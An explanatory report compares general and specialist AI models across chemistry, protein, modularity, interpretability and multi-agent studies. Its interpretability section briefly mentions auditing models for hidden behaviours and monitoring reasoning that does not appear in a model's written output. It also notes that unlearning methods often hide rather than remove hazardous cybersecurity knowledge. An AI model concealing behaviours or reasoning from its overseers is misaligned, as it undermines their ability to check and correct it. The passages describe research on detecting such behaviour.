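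The best general model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, and the best chemistry model, ChemDFM-R, answered 8.7%. Size is not the main reason for the gap, since GPT-OSS 20B scored 35.7% and is smaller than two of the three best chemistry models. But GPT-OSS 20B is also a newer kind of model, trained to reason at length before answering, so this comparison alone can't show what effect the chemistry training had.

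Most of the chemistry models tested did worse than the general models they were built from. For example, ether0 scored 6.5%, compared with 8.3% for the model it was built from. Only ChemDFM-R improved on its original, and only slightly. The chemistry models also gave answers in the required format less often, by 18 percentage points on average. A specialist that can't keep to an agreed format is hard to connect to the other parts of a modular system.

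Developers had trained these models for other tasks, and the training did help where it applied. Ether0 scored 17.5% on producing molecules, which resembles part of its training, but 0.1% on identifying atoms. Raja, Morris and Chai found the same unevenness in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026), which tested 16 models on the same molecules in nine notations. With SMILES notation, chemistry training raised accuracy at matching a description to a molecule from 0.27 to between 0.72 and 0.80. The chemistry-trained models scored much lower with notations that list every atom and bond, though general models often did best with those.

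Ordinary chemistry software is a better specialist for MolecularIQ's questions than any of the language models. It computes every answer exactly, and Bartmann and colleagues used it to mark the test. A hospital that needs to know how many rings a drug has should let its general model call that software, and has no reason to train a chemistry model for this.

### Proteins as text and as shapes

General models have also beaten specialised language models at many biological tasks. *LiveProteinBench* (2025) tested models on the properties and functions of proteins that researchers validated only after the start of 2025, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. The leading companies' general models were over 20% more accurate than the models specialised in biology. *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026) compared 13 models on 26 tasks. The specialist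 NatureLM-8x7B was generally below average, though no model was best at every task.

Such comparisons usually mix up breadth, size and training data. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) controls for the data. Its developers trained a very large general model on the same biological data as a specialist called Biology-Instruction, after rewriting the data as more fluent text. The general model scored 78.14 at predicting how strongly proteins fluoresce, compared with the specialist's 2.57, and 72.70 at predicting enzyme function, compared with 19.79. The developers concluded that general and specialised abilities reinforce each other. But their model was also much larger and had better-worded data. To isolate the effect of breadth, they would have to train a network of the same size on the rewritten biological data alone.

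General models can get some information from a protein's sequence alone, a string of letters standing for amino acids. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, changed a single amino acid in various enzymes. Claude Fable 5.2 classified 3 of 58 altered enzymes as active when the change was at a position needed for chemical activity, and all 58 when it was elsewhere. The researchers did not compare the models with specialist tools, but they cite PG-LLM, a test in which models ranked altered proteins by how well they work. In that test, the best of 13 general models beat most specialists that use only the sequence but scored below the leading specialist.

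Specialists are also improving at that task. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) describes VenusREM2, which set a record on ProteinGym, the collection that supplied most of PG-LLM's tasks. Its average rank correlation with laboratory measurements was 0.556 (1 would be a perfect ranking), 0.038 higher than the previous best. In *Generalists vs. Specialists*, Chen, Stanton and colleagues tested the design of new sequences under strict constraints and found that a language model could match or beat a specialised program on moderately difficult problems. The specialised programs were still competitive, and they needed less computing and preparation.

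The general models' advantage disappears when the answer is a three-dimensional shape. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, asked four leading chat models to write out the coordinates of proteins without tools. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and a score above about 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right. The baseline is a random walk, which places each amino acid at a realistic distance from the last but in a random direction.

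| System, on the same 180 proteins | FoldBench | CASP16 | CAMEO-style set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| Best of the four chat models | 0.213 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| Calpha, a general model joined to specialist parts | 0.821 | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| ESMFold, a specialist | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |

Calpha comes close to ESMFold on FoldBench and the CAMEO-style set but falls behind on CASP16. The CAMEO-style set is a weak test because copying the most similar known structure scores 0.844 on its full version.

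Calpha contains three main networks. ESM2, a specialist protein model, reads the sequence and passes lists of numbers to Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model. When someone asks for a structure, Qwen passes its own internal numbers to SimpleFold, another specialist, which generates the coordinates. The user sees one chat model that can discuss a protein and predict its structure, but researchers had already trained both specialists on proteins.

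Liu and colleagues also built a system that connects ESM2 directly to SimpleFold. It scored 0.822, 0.682 and 0.917 on the full sets, compared with 0.808, 0.635 and 0.900 for Calpha. Most of the difference came from proteins with 300 to 600 amino acids. The two systems trained for different amounts of time and on proteins of different lengths, so Calpha's route through the general model may not explain its lower scores. But there is no evidence that the general model's knowledge helped with folding, which would be the reason to use it.

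The protein training also lowered Qwen's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.4% to 70.3%. When the team cut general text from 25% to 15% of the training data, the score fell by about another five points, and folding did not improve. This is the kind of interference that Drexler described in 2019, when he doubted that one training process could serve many unrelated tasks. A larger network might have had room for both skills, and a larger share of general text might have protected Qwen's general abilities, but Liu and colleagues tested neither.

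The comparisons in chemistry and biology cover two kinds of specialist, with very different results. A specialised language model is usually a general model with some extra training, and a newer general model often outperforms it. ESMFold and VenusREM2 instead learned from sequences, structures or measurements that are scarce in ordinary text, and general models have not matched them. In the hospital's drug project, a general model is therefore probably the best choice for reading papers, while a specialist should still estimate how tightly a drug binds to a protein.

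### The cost of one large model

In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler returned to specialisation and argued for it on cost. He pictured knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by ever more specialised fields. A single model holding all of it would have to be enormous, and the cost of training a model grows with the square of its size. Many smaller specialists, directed by a general model, could hold more knowledge for the same money.

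The square comes from two rules of thumb. For each token, a network does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and the training program does about four more to work out the corrections. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, training therefore takes about

*C = 6 × N × D*

operations. In 2022, DeepMind researchers estimated that the best use of a fixed amount of computing is to train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Putting *D* = 20*N* into the formula gives *C* = 120*N*². A model with a tenth of the parameters then costs a hundredth as much to train.

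A model with 500 billion parameters would train on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The same computing budget could pay for any row of this table:

| Models | Tokens for each model | Parameters in total | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 500 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 500 billion | 10 trillion |
| 100 of 50 billion | 1 trillion | 5 trillion | 100 trillion |
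| 10,000 of 5 billion | 100 billion | 50 trillion | 1,000 trillion |

Drexler concluded that the smaller models together have 10 or 100 times the capacity for information. But their capacities add up only if they train on different data, and the number of tokens this takes, in the last column, grows as fast as the column before it. If there are only 10 trillion good tokens, the hundred models together will read each one ten times on average, and much of what they store will be the same.

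Each of the 10,000 small models needs 100 billion tokens, about 75 billion words, or 750,000 long books. Few specialised fields have produced that much text. A model of lung pharmacology would have to make up the difference with general text, so it would store much the same things as the other small models. The case for specialists is stronger in fields with plentiful data of other kinds, such as satellite images or genetic sequences.

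Training compute also grows with the square of model size only if smaller models get fewer tokens, and developers often don't train them that way. If every model trains on the same 10 trillion tokens, compute is proportional to size. The same budget then trains one model of 500 billion parameters, ten of 50 billion or a hundred of 5 billion. The total is 500 billion parameters in each case, so the smaller models no longer have an advantage in combined capacity.

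Qwen3-8B, one of Drexler's own examples of a strong small model, illustrates this. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For Qwen3-8B, that is more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, over 200 times the rule's recommended ratio. Alibaba also trained its small models to imitate the outputs of its larger ones. Qwen3-8B takes little compute to run, but its ability came from a great deal of data and a big general model.

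Another objection is that every specialist has to learn the same basics, such as grammar, arithmetic and elementary science. Suppose these take up *K* billion parameters in each of the hundred models. If parameters are treated as shelf space, the collection's capacity for different information, in billions of parameters, is

*K + 100 × (50 − K)*.

If the basics fill half of each model, this comes to 2,525 billion parameters, about five times the capacity of the single large model instead of ten. The hundred models lose their advantage only if the basics take up more than about 45 of the 50 billion parameters in each. Duplication is therefore not a serious problem for the hundred models, but it rules out the 10,000, because basics that need 25 billion parameters don't fit into a model with 5 billion.

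The formula also leaves out transfer between fields. If training in statistics makes a network better at chemistry, separately trained specialists miss that benefit, however many parameters they have. Intern-S1-Pro's results suggest that the benefit may be large, while Calpha's suggest that it may be close to zero for folding. Transfer probably differs from one pair of fields to another, so the formula can't account for it with a single number.

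Drexler acknowledged other difficulties with specialist models. Someone has to decide where one is worth having, collect its data and judge its answers. The people able to do this are in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and few of them know how to train networks. He thought AI companies had kept enlarging general models because they could find money more easily than expert time. He expected the obstacle to shrink as AI systems learned to help experts build their own models.

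### Shared ancestors and cheaper use

Fine-tuning answers several of the objections to Drexler's calculation. A developer can train one general model with 50 billion parameters using 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, then make a hundred specialists by training copies of it on 10 billion more tokens each. Training all the copies takes another 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, bringing the total to 2% of the operations needed to train the 500-billion-parameter model. The developer has to teach the basics only once, and each specialist starts with whatever the general model gained from learning many fields together.

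But the hundred copies together have far less than a hundred times the capacity of one model, because most of what they store is the same. They are also likely to share the original model's blind spots. And a specialist can perform worse than the original, as happened with the chemistry models. Some loss of general ability may not matter if another model handles the general work, but the specialist still has to interpret requests correctly and answer in the right format.

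The argument that specialists save computation is stronger when applied to running the models. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 50 billion parameters needs a tenth as many operations as one with 500 billion. Suppose customers generate 300 trillion tokens over a model's lifetime. The large model would need 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times as many as its training took. If it handled only a tenth of the tokens, to assign tasks and read the results, and specialists with 50 billion parameters handled the rest, the total would be about a fifth as much.

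Specialists can provide this saving even if they know no more than the large model, as long as they are good enough at their own jobs. Barnett expected specialised models to survive for the same reason. The saving shrinks if the large model has to check everything they produce. Mixture-of-experts networks get a similar saving inside one network by using only some of their parameters for each token.

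Drexler's revised view treats general ability as a specialty of its own, with large models interpreting requests, tracking context and directing the other components. He gave the example of Biomni, a biomedical system in which a language model can use 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he wrote that AI systems with several components had become dominant, which can be true even if one network does nearly all the thinking.

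*AssayBench* (2026) compared Biomni with general models used on their own. The task was to predict which genes would matter in a laboratory screen, an experiment that tests many genes at once. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better than Biomni and the language models specialised in biology. On the newest screens, however, scores fell more for methods based on language models than for a small network trained for the task. Part of the general models' lead may therefore have come from training data that described the older screens.

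Tools add little to a task like this if the general model's training data already included most of the information they provide. They help far more with protein folding. A chat model that writes the coordinates itself scores about 0.2, but it should score between 0.75 and 0.9 if it can call ESMFold and return the result.

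## Whether a single network divides itself into parts

When a chat model calls ESMFold, the two networks are clearly separate. Drexler also expected a division of labour inside single networks, wherever a task divides naturally. Researchers have looked for this division by clustering a network's neurons, searching for the weights a task depends on, and removing parts to see what fails. They have also asked why a network would develop parts at all, when its training usually rewards only correct answers.

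### What makes networks evolve modules

Some early answers came from simulated evolution. A program keeps the networks in a population that do a task best, copies them with random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon repeatedly switched the task between goals that combined the same subgoals in different ways. For example, a network might have to report whether the inputs match in both of two pairs, and then whether they match in at least one. A part that checks a single pair helps with both goals.

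According to *Evolution of Modularity*, an online summary of the work, Kashtan and Alon evolved some logic circuits under a fixed goal and others under a goal that changed every 20 generations. The circuits with a fixed goal became highly non-modular, while those with changing goals became modular. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) adds that the networks evolved under changing goals had a module for each subgoal, and that evolution quickly rewired the connections between modules when the goal changed. Under a constant goal, even a network that started out modular soon gained connections that improved its performance but made its modules less distinct.

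Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, obtained modules without changing the goal. The task was to determine whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image both contained certain patterns. In 50 runs, the program selected networks only for correct answers. In another 50, it also selected for short connections, but less strongly. The modularity score below is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance, for the division into modules that makes this difference largest.

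| Result | Correct answers only | Correct answers and short connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score after 25,000 generations | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put the left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt when the goal changed from "both halves" to "either half" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt to the opposite change | 222.5 | 12 |

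Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Some networks with hardly any modularity performed perfectly, which helps to explain why selecting only for correct answers did not produce modules. Adding a connection cost also raised modularity, though by less, when the task was to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on. That task does not divide into parts, so clusters in a network do not prove that its task has separate parts.

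Pre-training a language model somewhat resembles changing goals, since texts on physics, accounting and chemistry all use the same arithmetic. Salatiello suggests that changing goals may explain why networks trained on several tasks have become more modular in some studies. Pre-training has less in common with a connection cost, because in most networks a connection between any two neurons in neighbouring layers takes the same amount of computing. The evolved networks were also tiny and changed by random mutation, so the experiments offer possible causes of modularity but no way to predict how modular a large language model will be.

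### Clusters in trained networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for clusters in networks that had learned in the usual way. Their program divides the neurons into 12 groups, trying to keep strong connections inside the groups, and scores the result with

*n-cut = Σ W(X<sub>i</sub>) / vol(X<sub>i</sub>)*.

Here *W(X<sub>i</sub>)* is the total strength of the connections that leave group *i*, and *vol(X<sub>i</sub>)* is the total strength of all its neurons' connections. A lower score means clearer clusters. If the groups were random and equal in size, about eleven twelfths of each group's connections would leave it, giving a score of about 11. The team's small networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training.

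A network with a few strong weights and many weak ones can look clustered by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the clusters again. If the trained network is more clustered than nearly all its shuffled copies, the clusters depend on where training put the strong weights. Six large networks that recognise objects in photographs were each more clustered than 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Smaller networks gave mixed results. One mid-sized design was usually no more clustered than its shuffled copies, except with certain training methods that randomly switched off neurons and later deleted weak weights.

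To see whether independent subtasks produce clusters, the team trained networks on pairs of small images placed side by side. Some networks had to add the two digits. Others saw two images of the same digit and only had to name it. As the team had predicted, the adding networks showed a larger gain in clustering over their shuffled copies than the naming networks did, but their raw clustering scores were no better.

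### Removing the weights a task needs

A cluster of strongly connected neurons may not have an identifiable function. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, instead chose a subtask and looked for the weights it depends on. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a "mask" that keeps or removes each weight. They trained the mask on examples of that subtask alone and penalised it for keeping weights, so it ended up keeping roughly those the subtask needs. They could then remove those weights and test what the network could still do.

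One network partly specialised when it learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, giving the last two digits of the answer. It used 3.8 times as many weights for multiplication as for addition, and the two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than near the input and output.

In another task, the networks had to compute two separate sums, *a + b* and *c + d*. They learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights, whereas a programmer would write one addition routine and use it twice. When the researchers removed the weights for the first sum, a simple network's accuracy fell to 20% on that sum but stayed at 94% on the other. A recurrent network works in several steps, so it could have used the same adder for each sum in turn, but in the same test it scored 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second.

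Csordás and colleagues think reuse is difficult for networks because the weights that carry numbers to a shared part also tend to alter those numbers. Networks may also reuse little because they have spare capacity. In a further experiment, a network learned a series of closely related tasks and shared few weights between them until it had almost no unused weights left. A language model has far more to learn than a network that adds numbers, so it might share more.

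The lack of reuse also affected new combinations of familiar elements. The researchers trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves. They then trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other commands were combined with other words. With only the weights that the mask kept, the network often failed on combinations with "jump". It had apparently learned some combinations separately rather than one rule for "twice". That would be a serious weakness in research, where unfamiliar combinations are common.

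These results support only part of Drexler's expectation. The networks divided labour, but not into services that other parts could call on. Correcting an error in one of the two adders would not correct it in the other.

### Mixture-of-experts networks

In a mixture-of-experts network, designers build in the parts and leave training to decide what each one does. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. In an ordinary network, part of each layer is a large block of neurons that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts network replaces that block with many blocks, the experts, and handles each token as follows:

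1. A small component called the router gives each expert a score for this token. With four experts, the scores might be 2, 1, 0 and −1.
2. The router keeps the highest scores, here 2 and 1, and converts them into shares that add up to one, here 0.73 and 0.27.
3. The two chosen experts process the token's numbers, while the others do nothing.
4. The network multiplies each expert's output by its share and adds the results to the token's list.

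If *x* is the token's list before this step, *E<sub>i</sub>(x)* the output of expert *i* and *g<sub>i</sub>* its share, the new list is

*y = x + Σ g<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(x)*,

where the sum covers only the chosen experts. The next layer has its own router and its own experts, so one token passes through many experts on its way to the output.

Salatiello describes a trade-off in the design of routers. End-to-end training works easily if every expert contributes to every token, but the network then saves no computing. The router can reduce computing by switching most experts off, but training errors cannot pass through an all-or-nothing choice. Developers of large language models usually compromise by letting errors adjust how much each chosen expert contributes. They often also discourage the router from overusing a few experts, which can work against a division by subject because a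 batch of chemistry papers would overload a chemistry expert.

The experts often specialise in features of the text other than its subject. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues examined a network with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. The router used a similar mix of experts for papers on biology and philosophy, but tended to send the indentation in computer code to the same experts. In *OLMoE* (2024), Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues found more division by subject in a network with 64 smaller experts per layer, eight of which process each token. Some of these experts processed scientific papers or code far more often than chance would predict.

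Developers can also assign subjects to experts by training each expert separately. The Allen Institute for AI and its partners did this in 2025 with FlexOlmo. Each owner of a private dataset starts from the same public model and trains a new expert alongside a frozen copy of the public one, so the new expert learns to work with it. The owners share their experts but not their data, and the developers combine the experts into one network without joint training. On 31 tasks, the combined model improved on the public one by an average of 41%. It also beat a mixture-of-experts network trained on all the data at once, using the same amount of computing.

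An owner can later withdraw an expert, and the rest of the network will still work. In the hospital's drug project, a drug company could contribute an expert trained on confidential assays and take it back when a contract ends. But the experts all start from the same public model and rely on its frozen parts, so a network built from scratch would not fit.

### What single neurons do

In late 2026, researchers also argued about whether individual neurons, the smallest parts of a network, have identifiable functions. Many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image network fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If so, looking at neurons one by one would reveal little about how the network divides its work.

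Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish this view but rejected it in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the famous neuron detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity count separately) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Many apparent mixtures of jobs seem to arise because a neuron's job broadens during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

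Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on what counts as one job. His 2023 project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a somewhat fairer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now thinks about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, the network from the 2023 project, have one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

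Researchers can also judge a neuron by its effect on the network's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect is easy to describe, but the neuron would not fit into a module for either computing or religion.

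Shone and Dunlap also tried to make models get facts wrong, and usually had to change many neurons to do it. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, which makes the fact easier to trace but no easier to remove.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of its experts' neuron activity on each run, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant function, though some had a mix of functions. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to distinguish passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

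Even if each neuron has a clear job, a network is modular only if the links between groups of neurons are weak. But in a language model, every layer reads from and adds to the same list of numbers for each token. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that concepts are compressed in this shared list, which has fewer entries than there are concepts, and not in the neurons. If so, the neurons may be readable while the list that connects them is much harder to read. Nanda adds that knowing some of what each neuron does doesn't give a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with another.

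### Testing, replacing and owning an internal part

People can already test some of a network's internal parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than a classifier trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

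Removing a part is harder. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had retrained to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead. A hospital whose model had learned confidential patient records could not assume that such retraining would erase them, even if the model stopped outputting them.

To replace a part, engineers would have to find all of it and build a new one that encodes information the same way as the rest of the network. FlexOlmo's developers avoided this problem by training every expert alongside the same frozen model. Owners can withdraw their experts because the developers planned for that before training, rather than looking for useful clusters in a finished network.

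Researchers are unlikely to have a full list of a large model's parts soon. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks down into understandable components, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning that doesn't appear in their written output, so the team wants to monitor their internal activity directly.

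Internal parts also do little to settle the dispute between Drexler and his critics, since Ngo too thought that a general system might well contain modules. Even if a network had separate groups of neurons for chemistry and statistics, the hospital would still depend on one supplier for both.

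## One agent or several: controlled comparisons of 2025 and 2026

The hospital can also divide its drug project among several agents running on the same model. A single agent keeps every paper, record and intermediate result in one context, but language models overlook more as the context grows. Several agents each work with less text, but they risk handoff loss whenever one summarises its work for another.

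In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tried to measure which drawback is larger. Earlier comparisons were often unfair because teams of agents usually generate more text than a single agent, which might have done as well if allowed to generate as much.

### Why an ideal single agent cannot lose

The theoretical case for one agent rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply to agents. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* a message that one agent writes from *C* for another. The mutual information *I(Y; C)* is the amount, in bits, by which knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Because *M* comes from *C* alone,

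*I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)*.

A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

Suppose that half of the candidate drugs are dangerous for patients with kidney disease, and that the papers contain a warning for every dangerous drug and for no others. The papers then provide one bit of information about each drug. If the reading agent leaves a fifth of the warnings out of its summary, then of every 100 drugs, 40 have a warning in the summary and 60 do not, and 10 of those 60 are dangerous. The summary provides only about 0.61 bits per drug. If the next agent has only the summary, it will be wrong about at least one drug in ten on average, however long it reasons.

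A short proof shows that one agent can do at least as well. An agent with the whole context could write the same message, ignore everything else, and continue exactly as the second agent would have. It would then make the same errors, and it might make fewer if it used the rest of the context.

The theorem assumes that the agent can ignore everything else in its context. Tran and Kiela call this perfect context utilisation, and it is the weak point in practice. The theorem compares the best possible readers of *C* and *M*, but a real model can't set aside 100,000 tokens at will. If *C′* is the part of the context that the model effectively uses, *C′* might be less informative than *M*, even though *C* is guaranteed to be at least as informative. An agent that reads only ten papers may notice a warning that an agent given five hundred misses.

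Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, prove a companion result. If messages can be of any length, a team can pass on the whole context every time and reproduce a single agent exactly. Any advantage or disadvantage of dividing the context must therefore come from shortening it. In simplified notation, they write the gain from a handoff as

*gain = H(C | M) − β × [I(Y; C) − I(Y; M)]*.

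The first term is the amount of context that the message leaves out, and the bracketed term is the useful information lost with it. The weight *β* is larger for stronger models, which can find the relevant information in a cluttered context and so benefit less from a shorter one.

Yu and colleagues ran 18 comparisons on five sets of tasks with three models. In one control, a single agent followed the team's plan but kept everything in a shared context, so that only the handoffs differed. The teams had an advantage when their messages kept nearly everything that mattered, especially with weaker models. That advantage shrank or reversed when the messages lost useful information, especially with stronger models. This fits Shah's prediction that integrated systems win with scale. However, Yu and colleagues treat *β* as a reflection of the model's general ability and don't measure it separately,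 so the formula is better at explaining the pattern afterwards than it would have been at predicting it.

### Multi-step questions with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. They used four models and two question sets, FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue. Each system had the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning. The budget did not include the question or the final answer.

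The single agent could use the whole budget in one attempt. In the main team design, a planner split the question into steps, agents worked through the steps in order with equal shares of the budget, and a final agent combined their results. Tran and Kiela also tried parallel subtasks, parallel roles such as fact-finder and sceptic, debate, and independent attempts with a judge. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over all models and both question sets.

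| Thinking-token budget | One agent | Step-by-step team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams were clearly ahead only with a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in either arrangement. At every larger budget, Tran and Kiela found the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

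The closest thing to an exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate scored 3 to 5 points higher than the ordinary single agent at every budget from 500 tokens up. This may be partly because Gemini models often stopped reasoning long before they reached the budget limit. A team calls the model several times, so it generates more reasoning under the same limit. When Tran and Kiela instructed the single agent to consider possible ambiguities before answering, it came within about 3 points of debate at all of these budgets.

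They also compared the reasoning of one agent with that of the step-by-step team on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 124 questions only the single agent was right, and on 72 only the team was, although the team wrote about twice as much. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. This is handoff loss or something very close to it. But the single agent dropped a correct answer in the same way in 9 of the 72, so a shared context doesn't prevent all such losses. On the questions that only the team got right, it had considered about twice as many people, places and other named things.

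Tran and Kiela tested what happens when an agent can't use its context well by deleting words from the text, masking them, replacing them with random ones, or adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. The single agent still led when they masked or replaced 30% of the text, but the step-by-step team did better at 70%. The single agent kept a small lead at the highest level of deletion, and it led at every level of added irrelevant sentences.

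Most of the text in a long research project is accurate but irrelevant. The irrelevant sentences resemble it more closely than the random words do, and the single agent won in that condition. But the questions were short, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens after hundreds of pages.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Answering a chain of questions is naturally sequential, so it may be an unfavourable test for teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents on a wider range of tasks, in which they had to use tools and respond to the results. The current version of the paper reports 260 configurations, each combining a model, a set of tasks and an arrangement of agents. Other papers often cite the first version, which reported 180.

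The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers a program joins together without comparing them;
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results;
- a decentralised team, in which the agents debate with one another;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

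The table gives average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks. The percentages in brackets and in the last column are changes relative to the single agent.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | +57% |
| Finding information on many websites (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9.2%) | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 66.4% (+5.6%) | −11% |
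| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2.1%) | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39.1%) | −70% |

The sixth set, Terminal-Bench, consists of tasks done by typing commands into a terminal. Compared with a single agent, independent agents did about 2% better and the centralised team did 19% worse.

The financial questions divide well because one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third assesses its operations. Planning in Minecraft doesn't divide this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The large losses on PlanCraft are therefore partly the result of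 dividing a job that there was no good reason to divide. A team that was free to give such a task to one agent might avoid most of them.

The amount of computation wasn't exactly equal either. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same overall limit on steps, and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for all of them. But the single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while the teams took between 11.4 and 44.3. This extra work may account for some of the teams' gain on financial analysis, but it can't explain why they did worse on planning.

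#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents brings falling returns, and often losses, once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In the equation they fitted to the results, the main effect of adding agents is proportional to

*0.040 − 0.236 × P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect becomes negative when *P* exceeds 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. A plausible reason is that a better single agent leaves fewer errors for a team to correct, while the cost of coordination stays the same.

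The true threshold could be well above or below 45%, because the data are compatible with any value from −0.074 to 0.155 in place of 0.040. The 0.236 is also no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105) when the calculation accounts for the data coming from only six sets of tasks. And the decentralised team did slightly better than the single agent on WorkBench, even though the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time there.

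If the threshold is roughly right, teams should become less useful for any given task as models improve, as Shah would expect. Kim and colleagues' results for three newer models are mixed. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2's success rate rose only from 45% alone to 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro's rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The two Gemini models were as strong as GPT-5.2 on an index of general ability, so the gain from a team depends on how well a model does the particular task alone.

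#### Errors and predictions

The study reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, compared with a single agent. These factors are estimates, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation coordination failures caused. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. For example, independent agents failed 63% of the time on average and single agents 53%.

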